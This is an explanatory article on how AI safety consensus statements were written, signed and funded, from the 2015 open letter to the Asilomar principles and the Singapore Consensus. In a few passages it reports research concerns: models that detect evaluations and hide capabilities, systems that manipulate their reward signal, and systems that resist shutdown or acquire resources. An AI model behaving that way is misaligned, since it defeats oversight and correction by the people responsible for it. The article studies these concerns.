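# Academic-led consensus statements on AI safety research priorities

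## What a scientific consensus statement is and how agreement is reached

A consensus statement presents the shared view of a named group of experts, reached through a stated procedure. Since 2015, groups led largely by university researchers have published several such statements on which problems in AI safety most need research. AI safety research here means technical work on making AI systems do what people intend, measuring the risks they pose and limiting the harm when they fail. The statements differ in form. Thousands of people signed the earliest, twenty-five people wrote another, and two came from conferences that Singapore hosted.

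Medicine has used consensus statements for decades and has written rules for them. *ACVIM‐Endorsed Statements*, a guide for veterinary specialists, reserves consensus statements for questions on which the evidence is too limited, poor or varied to support a practice guideline, and describes the method as "substituting expert opinion for objective fact". Evidence in AI safety is similarly limited, since many of the systems in question did not exist when the experts wrote about them. Readers often have little else to check a statement against, so they have to judge it by who took part and how they reached agreement.

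Medical researchers often reach agreement using the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, then answer again over several rounds as the organisers refine the items. Anonymity guards against problems that *ACCORD guideline for reporting consensus-based methods in biomedical research and clinical practice* describes in unstructured meetings, where one person can dominate the discussion and the organisers can portray a decision as unanimous when participants were divided. The finished guideline, *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, was itself developed through a Delphi process. Of the 72 panellists recruited, 58 completed the first round, 54 the second and 51 the third. None of the AI statements describes a Delphi process.

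### Four kinds of document

An open letter is a finished text that anyone may sign. The first on AI safety research priorities was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology. The letter is a few paragraphs long and recommends more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. A longer article of the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), published in AI Magazine, gives the details. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is only one sentence, stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts take such risks seriously, a purpose that open letters serve well.

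The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are harder to classify because they are both a voted text and an open letter. People at a conference voted on the 23 short principles, which cover research, ethics and longer-term issues, and the institute then opened them for signature.

A co-authored consensus paper argues a case at length, and each author answers for its content. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the journal Science, and its 25 authors call it a "short consensus paper". They argue that safety research and regulation have fallen behind the technology, and they call on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use.

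For a conference synthesis, the organisers circulate a draft, participants comment on it, and the writers revise it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), are conference syntheses. Both are long catalogues of technical problems, and the second states that it is "not a policy document". Most of the people named at the front are contributors who commented on the text or attended the meeting that shaped it, which commits them to much less than authorship would.

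In an evidence assessment, researchers collect existing findings and judge how strong they are. The main example in this field is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition was published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. Governments mandated the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. A team of more than 30 people writes the text, and outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept and have full discretion over the content. The UK AI Security Institute,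 a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations. It also carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported it. This makes it an unusual kind of consensus, since over 100 experts contributed but none of them has to agree with its conclusions. Its value lies in the review, because people with very different interests could criticize the draft before publication.

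A research agenda differs from an assessment in that it sets tasks for researchers. For example, the International AI Safety Report warns that AI models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The 2026 Singapore Consensus starts from the same observation and asks researchers to build evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. It describes itself as an "agenda-focused complement" to the report.

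### What the procedures show about belief

Behind the four kinds of document stand four ways of claiming agreement: a vote with a threshold, co-authorship, consultation on a draft, and open signature. (The evidence assessment uses consultation, with the writers free to overrule the people they consult.)

A vote with a threshold measures agreement only among the people who take part, however high the threshold is. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017), the organisers' own account, reports that every principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants. That is high by medical standards. Delphi studies commonly use thresholds of 70 to 80%, according to *Using the Behaviour Change Wheel and modified Delphi method*, a study of stop-smoking medicines, and there is no universal threshold for consensus. *APKASS 2024 consensus statement on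 anterior cruciate ligament reconstruction, Part I*, which is based on a face-to-face vote by surgeons, acknowledges that its 75% threshold was arbitrary and that conformity may have influenced some votes.

A high threshold also removes whatever the participants dispute, and people tend to accept the remaining wording for different reasons. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the Asilomar principles, agreed with the one that warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, then added, "Yet this principle bothers me". He read it as suggesting that superhuman AI was close, which he thought distracted from nearer problems such as job loss. A tally of support for the principle would count Weld as a supporter without recording this concern.

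Co-authorship is much better evidence of what individuals think, because authors stake their reputations on the text and can hold out until a sentence is changed. It is poor evidence of what a field thinks, because authors choose one another and readers rarely learn who declined the invitation. The abstract of the Science paper states that researchers lack a consensus on how extreme risks from AI arise and how to manage them, so calling it a "consensus paper" can only refer to agreement among its 25 authors.

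Consultation on a draft shows that a group of people had the opportunity to object and that the drafters believe they dealt with the objections. Both Singapore documents say that the text was revised over several rounds of written and spoken feedback to "synthesise points of broad consensus". Neither reports a vote, so a reader cannot tell whether ninety people strongly wanted a given item on the list or fifteen did and the rest let it pass. It is easy to let an item pass when the list is long, since few people will fight to remove a research topic that they merely find dull. Contributors to the 2025 Singapore Consensus took part as individuals, so the OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees among them did not commit their companies to anything.

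Open signature collects the most names but probably provides the least information per name. Each signatory was willing to support the text as a whole, but nobody counts the people who read it and didn't sign. The Future of Life Institute (2016) says on its signatories page that it checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the names. It marks a signature as "verified" only after direct contact with the person or a public declaration by them. These checks help establish whether the signatories are real, but not what they know about AI. At one count, 1,200 AI and robotics researchers had signed the Asilomar principles, about a third of the total, along with 2,342 other people. The totals also keep growing for years. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, reported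 just over 70 signatures on the 2015 letter on 11 January of that year. The counter on the letter's own page stands at 11,251.

### What "academic-led" means

All these statements are academic-led in the sense that most of their drafters came from universities and university-linked institutes. But the degree varies, because someone else usually calls the meeting, pays for it or controls publication.

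Three people, all at universities, wrote the 2015 research agenda. It came out of a conference that Jaan Tallinn paid for, according to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, a blog post from a Cambridge humanities centre. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk organised the event with the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had co-founded both organisations, and he signed the letter. The Science paper has 25 authors, 24 of whom list a university affiliation, and an outside party, the journal, decided whether to publish it. Several of the professors also disclosed company ties. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, and Jeff Clune advised Google DeepMind.

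In Singapore, the government was the convener. Two of the five writing coordinators in 2025 worked for the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. By 2026 the steering committee included an official of that agency and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Max Tegmark is listed under MIT in the 2025 document and under the Future of Life Institute in the 2026 one. Both affiliations are accurate, which suggests that "academic" alone is not a precise description of the people involved.

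Whoever chooses the members of a panel partly determines what the panel will agree on. Medical panels acknowledge this as a possible source of bias. In *Maternal RSV Vaccination and Complementary Infant-Protection Strategies in Singapore*, a panel of seven vaccine experts warns that the funder nominated them, and publishes the full votes and the reasons for dissent.

The documents also share contributors. Six of the eight members of the 2025 Singapore planning committee had co-written the Science paper, including Bengio, who had signed the 2015 letter and chairs the International AI Safety Report. The five documents are therefore not independent samples of expert opinion, even where they agree.

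| Document and date | Convener | Procedure | Who stands behind it | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, open letter, January 2015 | Future of Life Institute, with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Open signature, after a conference | Over 70 signatories at first; 11,251 on the counter | More research on making AI robust and beneficial |
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Vote with a 90% threshold, then open signature | 5,720 signatures on the counter | Develop AI under 23 principles, including funding for research on its beneficial use |
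| Bengio and colleagues, May 2024 | The authors themselves; published in Science | Co-authorship | 25 authors | At least one-third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use; binding government oversight |
| Singapore Consensus, first version, May 2025 | Government of Singapore | Consultation on a draft | More than 100 participants from 11 countries | Research on risk assessment, trustworthy development and control after deployment |
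| Singapore Consensus, revised version, July 2026 | Government of Singapore | Consultation on a draft | More than 100 participants from 13 countries | The same three areas, plus society's resilience to AI failures and misuse |

### Grades of evidence for influence

Organisers often call their statements influential, as the Future of Life Institute does on the page where it publishes the Asilomar principles. Testing such a claim requires first deciding what would count as evidence, and there are three grades of evidence.

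Adoption is the strongest, because a later law, budget or policy takes over the text by name. For example, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a resolution that Assembly Member Hoover introduced in June 2023, would, if passed, express the Legislature's support for the principles as guiding values for AI development and related public policy. Even adoption can change very little, because a resolution of support doesn't spend money or bind companies.

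The middle grade is citation, where a law, budget or policy refers to the statement without adopting it. A citation is decent evidence that somebody involved knew the text, but it doesn't show that the text changed what they wrote, since officials also cite experts to support what they have already decided. A citation counts for even less when the same people worked on both documents. The 2025 Singapore Consensus cites the International AI Safety Report and partly bases its structure on it, but Bengio chaired the report and sat on the planning committee for the Singapore Consensus.

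The weakest grade is resemblance, where a later measure looks like something the statement recommended. It is also by far the easiest to find. The Science paper recommended that AI companies make if-then commitments, which are promises to take specified safety measures if a system shows a specified dangerous capability. In 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. But some company commitments predate the paper. Among existing commitments on risk assessment, the 2026 Singapore Consensus cites documents from OpenAI and Anthropic that date from 2023, the year before the paper appeared. The companies that followed may have been heeding the paper, copying their competitors or preparing for regulation, and resemblance alone is not enough to establish which.

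## The 2015 open letter and its list of research priorities

The earliest of these statements came out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, brought together AI researchers from universities and companies with specialists in economics, law and ethics. According to the institute's page about the event, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no journalists attended and the Chatham House Rule applied, so nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission. The organisers wanted candid discussion and may well have got it, but outsiders cannot check who objected to what.

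Six of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee came from universities and five from companies, including all three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Sessions covered the economic effects of AI, the law and ethics of autonomous systems, and how and when researchers might create human-level AI. The most speculative session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about a hypothetical process in which machines improve themselves so quickly that they far surpass human intelligence. The speakers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared in 2014, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

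The open letter followed within days, with the research agenda attached. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, drafted the agenda with Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute. In a version dated 23 January 2015, they credit Janos Kramar and Richard Mallah with major input and name 17 people who gave feedback, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. AI Magazine printed the letter and the agenda at the end of the year.

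### Near-term research

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence," by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, lists examples of research, sorted into short-term and long-term. Despite its title, the paper does not rank them or estimate their costs.

The short-term part of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" starts with economics. It calls for forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and for research on policies such as retraining and a basic income. It also suggests that GDP per capita might be a poor measure of welfare in a heavily automated economy. Under law and ethics, the paper asks who should be liable when an autonomous vehicle causes harm. It says that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, carmakers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you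 notes. The conference programme had the same example with smaller numbers, which suggests that parts of the agenda closely followed the sessions. Other questions concern privacy and whether anyone could define autonomous weapons precisely enough to ban them.

The computer science part has four headings, each for a different way in which a system can fail.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" describes verification as proving that a system has certain formal properties, or answering the question "Did I build the system right?" Its example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers had checked mathematically against a formal specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. It suggests that engineers might verify AI designs too, by proving things about each component and combining the results. One obstacle is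 that a proof about ordinary software assumes a known machine, whereas a robot works in surroundings that its designers only partly understand. Another is that systems that learn are even harder to verify. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error will be at most ε", but mostly for unrealistically simple settings, and even there a meaningful guarantee requires a prohibitive amount of data.

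Validity is the question of whether the specification was right ("Did I build the right system?"). A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". This can be true and still useless, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is not what people wanted. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can catch this kind of mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

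Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating a system. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cites Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that exposed private data on servers. It argues that hardware and software with built-in protections could greatly reduce such flaws but not eliminate them, since any proof of security depends on its assumptions.

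Control covers what people can do about a system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). The example is how to design a self-driving car's transfer of control back to its driver. The broader research problem is to identify when a person should take over and which decisions most deserve human attention.

The four headings suit systems that engineers build from parts they understand. The short-term part discusses machine learning mainly as something that makes proofs harder. Ten years later, the Singapore Consensus grouped research priorities differently, from risk assessment to control after deployment.

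### Long-term research

The long-term part applies the same headings to AI that could learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that a non-negligible probability of such systems is enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

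The insurance comparison is weak because an insurer has to pay if the house burns down, while nobody could promise that research begun in 2015 would help with machines that nobody yet knew how to build. The argument works only if the research has a reasonable chance of being useful, and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" supports that claim with the particular problems it lists.

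Some of these problems are mathematical. If a system rewrites itself many times, engineers would like a proof that each new version is as reliable as the last. But Gödel's incompleteness theorems prevent a sufficiently powerful formal system from proving, in the obvious way, that another system like itself is reliable. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" leaves open whether anyone can get around this.

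Other research priorities concern values. No one could come close to writing a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, that captured even one body of law, and the law itself relies on people to apply it flexibly. A capable system trained by reward might manipulate its reward signal instead of doing the task. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* suggests inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by observing what they do.

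For security, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* proposes research on "containers" to confine a system whose behaviour nobody can yet trust. For control, it describes a problem that arises with almost any goal. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't finish the task once it is off. It has a similar reason to acquire resources. The paper calls systems that don't resist correction "corrigible" and says that both theoretical and practical work on building them appears tractable.

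### How people who disagreed could sign the same letter

The letter contains none of this long-term material and never mentions superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. It says that AI research is progressing steadily, that the benefits could be huge, and that researchers should study how to avoid "potential pitfalls", without naming any. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which hardly any AI researcher would dispute.

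This mild wording covered a disagreement about the likelihood of an intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell had chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008–09 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scholarly society. One of its subgroups reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but also thought more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable. The letter makes much the same compromise, since a person can doubt the scenario and still support the research. Horvitz and Selman were the third and fourth people to sign. Bostrom signed too, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests.

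The agenda accommodates both sides. It suggests that research on an intelligence explosion could "extend or critique" the institute's work. It also quotes a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were credible means of making them safe. Both men signed the letter. At least in 1994, they treated safety as an ordinary engineering concern that required no view about superintelligence.

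Other early signatories included Hassabis and his two DeepMind co-founders, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stephen Hawking. The letter had about 70 signatories on 11 January. By 18 January it had more than 4,000, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call*, which welcomed the letter's attention to autonomous weapons. When AI Magazine printed the letter, its editor put the number at nearly 7,000 and noted that the signatories included artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals. An older copy of the Future of Life Institute's own page gives "over 8,000", and the counter showed 11,251 in September 2026. Most signatories probably supported the general idea and had no particular opinion on verification.

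In the printed agenda, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark describe the signatures as support for "the research priorities outlined here". This is a stretch because the letter recommends research in general and cites the agenda as a source of examples, and because they kept editing the agenda after thousands of people had signed. In the January version, they ask how military commanders could use autonomous weapons so that responsibility would "be distributed". In the printed version, they ask how responsibility could stay with specific people, and add a question about whether oppressors or terrorists would favour such weapons.

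### The grants

On 15 January, ten days after the conference ended, Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for a research programme. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him giving the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore giving the money.

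The Future of Life Institute then invited proposals for a first round of about $6 million in grants. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for research projects and up to $1.5 million for a centre on AI policy. Applicants sent a short summary by 1 March, and the institute's panel invited some to write full proposals by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these confidentially, and a panel of scientists ranked them. The institute expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to law, ethics, economics and education.

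Almost 300 applicants competed for grants, and 37 teams won them (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The announced total was about $7 million, although the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later gave it as $6.5 million. Three projects studied how AI systems could learn human preferences by observing behaviour. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon worked on systems that explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, worked on systems that detect situations they cannot handle. Other grants funded research on the economic impact of AI and on superintelligence. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of human control over weapons and $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge research centre.

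Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, contributed $1,186,000 to the round because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Musk had capped his share at $6 million and required the institute to spend it evenly over three years, so the extra money also made room for shorter projects. Open Philanthropy admired the review panel's decisions but thought the process had been rushed. Advice to finalists to ask for less than $100,000 may have driven away some strong applicants, and deep learning, the technique behind most later progress in AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

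It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. The evidence that it prompted Musk's donation is his own statement and the timing. But he had also spoken at the conference and signed the letter, and CSER (2015) introduced him as one of its advisers when it announced the gift, so he did not need the letter to learn about AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the letter and the donation side by side as results of the conference, and there is no good way to separate the effect of the signatures from that of a weekend with the signatories.

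The link between the agenda and the grants is much firmer. In its call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute cited the letter, said it aimed to support the research the letter recommended, repeated the four headings with their definitions, and referred applicants to the agenda for more ideas. This is adoption by name, the strongest grade of evidence. However, the institute's own president had co-written the agenda. Dewey helped run the competition, Russell won a grant, and Dewey worked at the institute that formed the Oxford half of the new centre. Such overlaps were hard to avoid in a field this small, but they make the grants weak evidence that the agenda persuaded outsiders.

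The call also went further than the letter. It warned that creating human-level AI might be the last event in human history, and it gave priority to research that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Near-term work qualified if it was a likely first step towards long-term solutions. A sceptic who signed the letter to promote safer cars had therefore supported, perhaps unknowingly, a programme that favoured long-term concerns.

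Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gives the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy's own assessment, held with low confidence, was more mixed. It considered four projects particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight other grants went to people in the effective altruism movement, which aims to do the most good, and Open Philanthropy thought these people would probably have done similar work anyway. It had also become more worried about researchers relabelling existing work as safety research. The institute kept $4 million of Musk's gift for later, and its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* took its aims from the Asilomar principles, which came out of the follow-up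 to the Puerto Rico conference.

The best sign of influence beyond this circle comes from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Open Philanthropy understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, had contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including language similar to the institute's call in one of the NSF's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected that the grants had some connection to a US defence research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific information about a causal link.

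## How the Asilomar AI Principles were written and signed in 2017

Two years after its Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute held a second one, Beneficial AI 2017, at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA. An encyclopedia article, *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, gives the dates as 5 to 8 January 2017, while the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford says it began on the 3rd. The organisers wanted the attendees to settle the text, rather than leave it to three authors as in 2015, partly to find out whether the field had a shared view.

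### From a long list to 23 principles

According to the Future of Life Institute, the organisers reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats from AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They then looked for overlaps and simplified the list into a first set of principles. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that this was "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier proposals from Stanford, the White House and the IEEE, an engineers' association. He signed partly because he thought the field needed someone to consolidate the existing lists.

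Before the meeting, the organisers surveyed attendees at length, asking for improvements and additional principles, and revised the list significantly in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list and wrote detailed comments. They added several principles, improved others, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on how far they supported each version of each principle. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of attendees.

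The process resembled the Delphi method in surveying people twice and revising the text in between, but these participants argued face to face before the final survey. Gizmodo Australia reported that the discussions were "often contentious". The institute put many of the talks and panels on YouTube, but Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Conn (2017), in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, that the Chatham House Rule applied. The organisers don't identify who proposed or opposed anything in their account.

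A rule like this favours the wording with the fewest objectors, which may not be the wording most people like best. If 60% of attendees strongly prefer a demanding version of a principle and 40% reject it, but 95% can live with a milder version, the milder version goes on the list. Something like this may have happened at Asilomar, but the organisers do not report which principles or versions failed, or how many.

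The institute originally described the list as "by no means comprehensive" and "certainly open to differing interpretations", as quoted by Grebey in *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*.

### Who attended

The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), the conference booklet, has biographies of about 150 people. Many ran AI laboratories or would later do so. Demis Hassabis headed DeepMind, Yann LeCun directed AI research at Facebook, and Andrew Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu. Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, where Dario Amodei was then a research scientist. The academics included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Other participants included Jason Matheny, who ran IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies; Stephen Goose, who directed the arms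 division of Human Rights Watch; and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Only one participant, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, had a post at an Asian university.

A principle needed 90% support, so with roughly 150 voters, about 15 or 16 objections were enough to reject it. The booklet lists 18 employees of DeepMind, Google or Google's parent company, who could have blocked any principle by voting together. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, both known for their concern about superintelligence, had 15 staff and affiliates between them and could have come very close to doing the same. There is no sign that anyone voted as a bloc, but such a threshold gives any group of this size something close to a veto, and a drafter who knows this will avoid wording that any of these groups would hate.

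### The principles on research

The Future of Life Institute sorts the principles under three headings: five on research issues, 13 on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues.

The first principle, Research Goal, says that AI research should create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The list doesn't define "beneficial". Lin pointed out that it is rare to benefit everybody, and that maximizing benefits often means acting against some group's interests. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, defended the vagueness, telling Gizmodo Australia, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways". The vagueness may be a good way to start a conversation, but it also means that two supporters of the principle could want opposite things.

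Research Funding comes closest to setting a research agenda. Investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, and the principle gives four examples:

- how to make AI systems robust, so that they do what people want without malfunctioning or getting hacked
- how to increase prosperity through automation while people keep their resources and purpose
- how to update legal systems to keep pace with AI and manage its risks
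- which values to align AI with, and what legal and ethical status it should have

The 2015 agenda had already covered most of these topics. The Research Funding principle doesn't specify an amount or who should pay, so a company could spend a thousandth of its AI budget on such research and claim to follow the principle.

Science-Policy Link is the principle that there should be "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policy-makers. Research Culture is the principle that there should be cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, called this "a nice ideal" in *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017), but warned that some organisations, including governments, may not follow it. Lin worried that AI had no single community that could share a culture. Unlike doctors or lawyers, programmers,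 roboticists and data scientists share no required training or licence, so he expected a professional code of ethics to be very hard to impose.

Race Avoidance is the principle that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Safety work takes time, so a team that skips it can get ahead, which puts pressure on more careful teams to skip it too. Cooperation helps only if each team has some reason to believe that the others are also cooperating, and the principle includes no way to check. It also doesn't call for anyone to slow down. Both omissions probably made it easier for employees of competing companies to support.

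### The principles on ethics and values

Under the Safety principle, AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". In 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had described how hard it is to prove anything useful about a system that learns. Because the principle leaves open where verification is feasible, researchers can support it whether they think such proofs are essential or impossible. "Who can object to the safety one?" Lin asked, adding that safety also depends on policy and social norms.

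Under the more demanding Value Alignment principle, designers of highly autonomous systems should be able to assure that their "goals and behaviors" align with human values for as long as the systems operate. Anca Dragan of Berkeley told the institute that this is needed because a robot will optimize whatever people tell it to, so people must specify the world they actually want. Francesca Rossi, a research scientist at IBM, wanted to extend the principle to systems that work closely with people and leave the final decision to them.

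The principle requires AI to be aligned with human values but doesn't specify whose, and Research Funding, on the same list, treats "What set of values should AI be aligned with" as an open research question. Lin told Gizmodo Australia that people at Asilomar had talked a lot about alignment but had hardly discussed which values they meant. He worried that a system perfectly aligned with the wrong values would be a terrible technology. Yampolskiy raised the further difficulty that humanity's values change over time.

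Among the other principles under this heading, Failure Transparency is about explaining why an AI system caused harm, and Judicial Transparency is about explaining an AI system's part in a court's decision. Under Responsibility, designers and builders share in the moral consequences of how people use their systems. Under Human Values, AI systems should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. Personal Privacy is a right for people to control the data they generate, and Liberty and Privacy limits how far AI may curtail freedom by using such data. Shared Benefit and Shared Prosperity are about spreading the gains from AI widely. Under Non-subversion, people who control very powerful AI should improve, not undermine, the civic processes a healthy society needs.

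Two other principles are worded so that people who disagree can accept them. Human Control says people "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", which permits them to delegate everything if they choose to. AI Arms Race, a single sentence, opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but does not call for a ban on the weapons. Goose, who had co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and an official who funded research for spy agencies could both plausibly accept that. Dan Weld, the University of Washington computer scientist, hoped there would be no such race but complained in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that the principle had no "operational form". He said that a race takes two sides, and each will claim that it is only improving its accuracy and that the other should relax. The same complaint applies to Race Avoidance.

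### The principles on advanced AI

The last five principles deal with whether AI might come to surpass people at nearly everything, and how much anyone in 2017 should worry about it. This subject divided the field more than any other.

Capability Caution is the clearest example of a principle worded to accommodate disagreement. It begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. The disagreement is itself the reason for caution, because nobody should plan as though they knew how capable AI can become when experts disagree. However, the principle cautions only against confidently assuming that AI will stall, so confidently assuming that it will become superhuman does not violate it.

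The word "could" has a similar effect in the Importance principle. Advanced AI "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". Those who consider such a change unlikely can still agree that it is possible, and can take "commensurate" to mean very little care.

The Risks principle requires planning and mitigation efforts to be "commensurate" with the "expected impact" of the risks that AI systems pose, especially catastrophic or existential ones. An existential risk threatens human extinction or something comparably permanent, and expected impact usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), Lin objected that this calculation can mislead when the harm is enormous and the probability tiny. His example was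 a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but had a probability of only 0.000001%, or one in 100 million.

If such a catastrophe killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected loss would be 75 lives, which would justify some effort but hardly a global mobilisation. If the calculation also includes a quadrillion future people who would never be born, which the principle neither requires nor rules out, the expected loss rises to 10 million. Lin's figures are therefore a problem mainly for those who count future generations, as many people worried about existential risk do.

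Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also found the Risks principle too vague. He argued that attention should be proportional to how much good it would do, since a large risk that nobody can reduce may deserve less effort than a smaller one that people can. He also noted that the principle doesn't state that the default methods of building superhuman AI carry an appreciable existential risk, which he presented as a separate claim. Weld endorsed the principle but was uneasy because he thought it implied that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk. Given these opposing reservations, the wording was probably about as strong as 90% of the attendees would accept.

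The Recursive Self-Improvement principle covers AI systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Such systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". This is firmer language than most of the list uses, since only three of the 23 principles use "must" and all but one of the others use "should". But the principle doesn't specify the measures or who would impose them. Read literally, it also leaves out systems that learn to improve themselves without being designed to.

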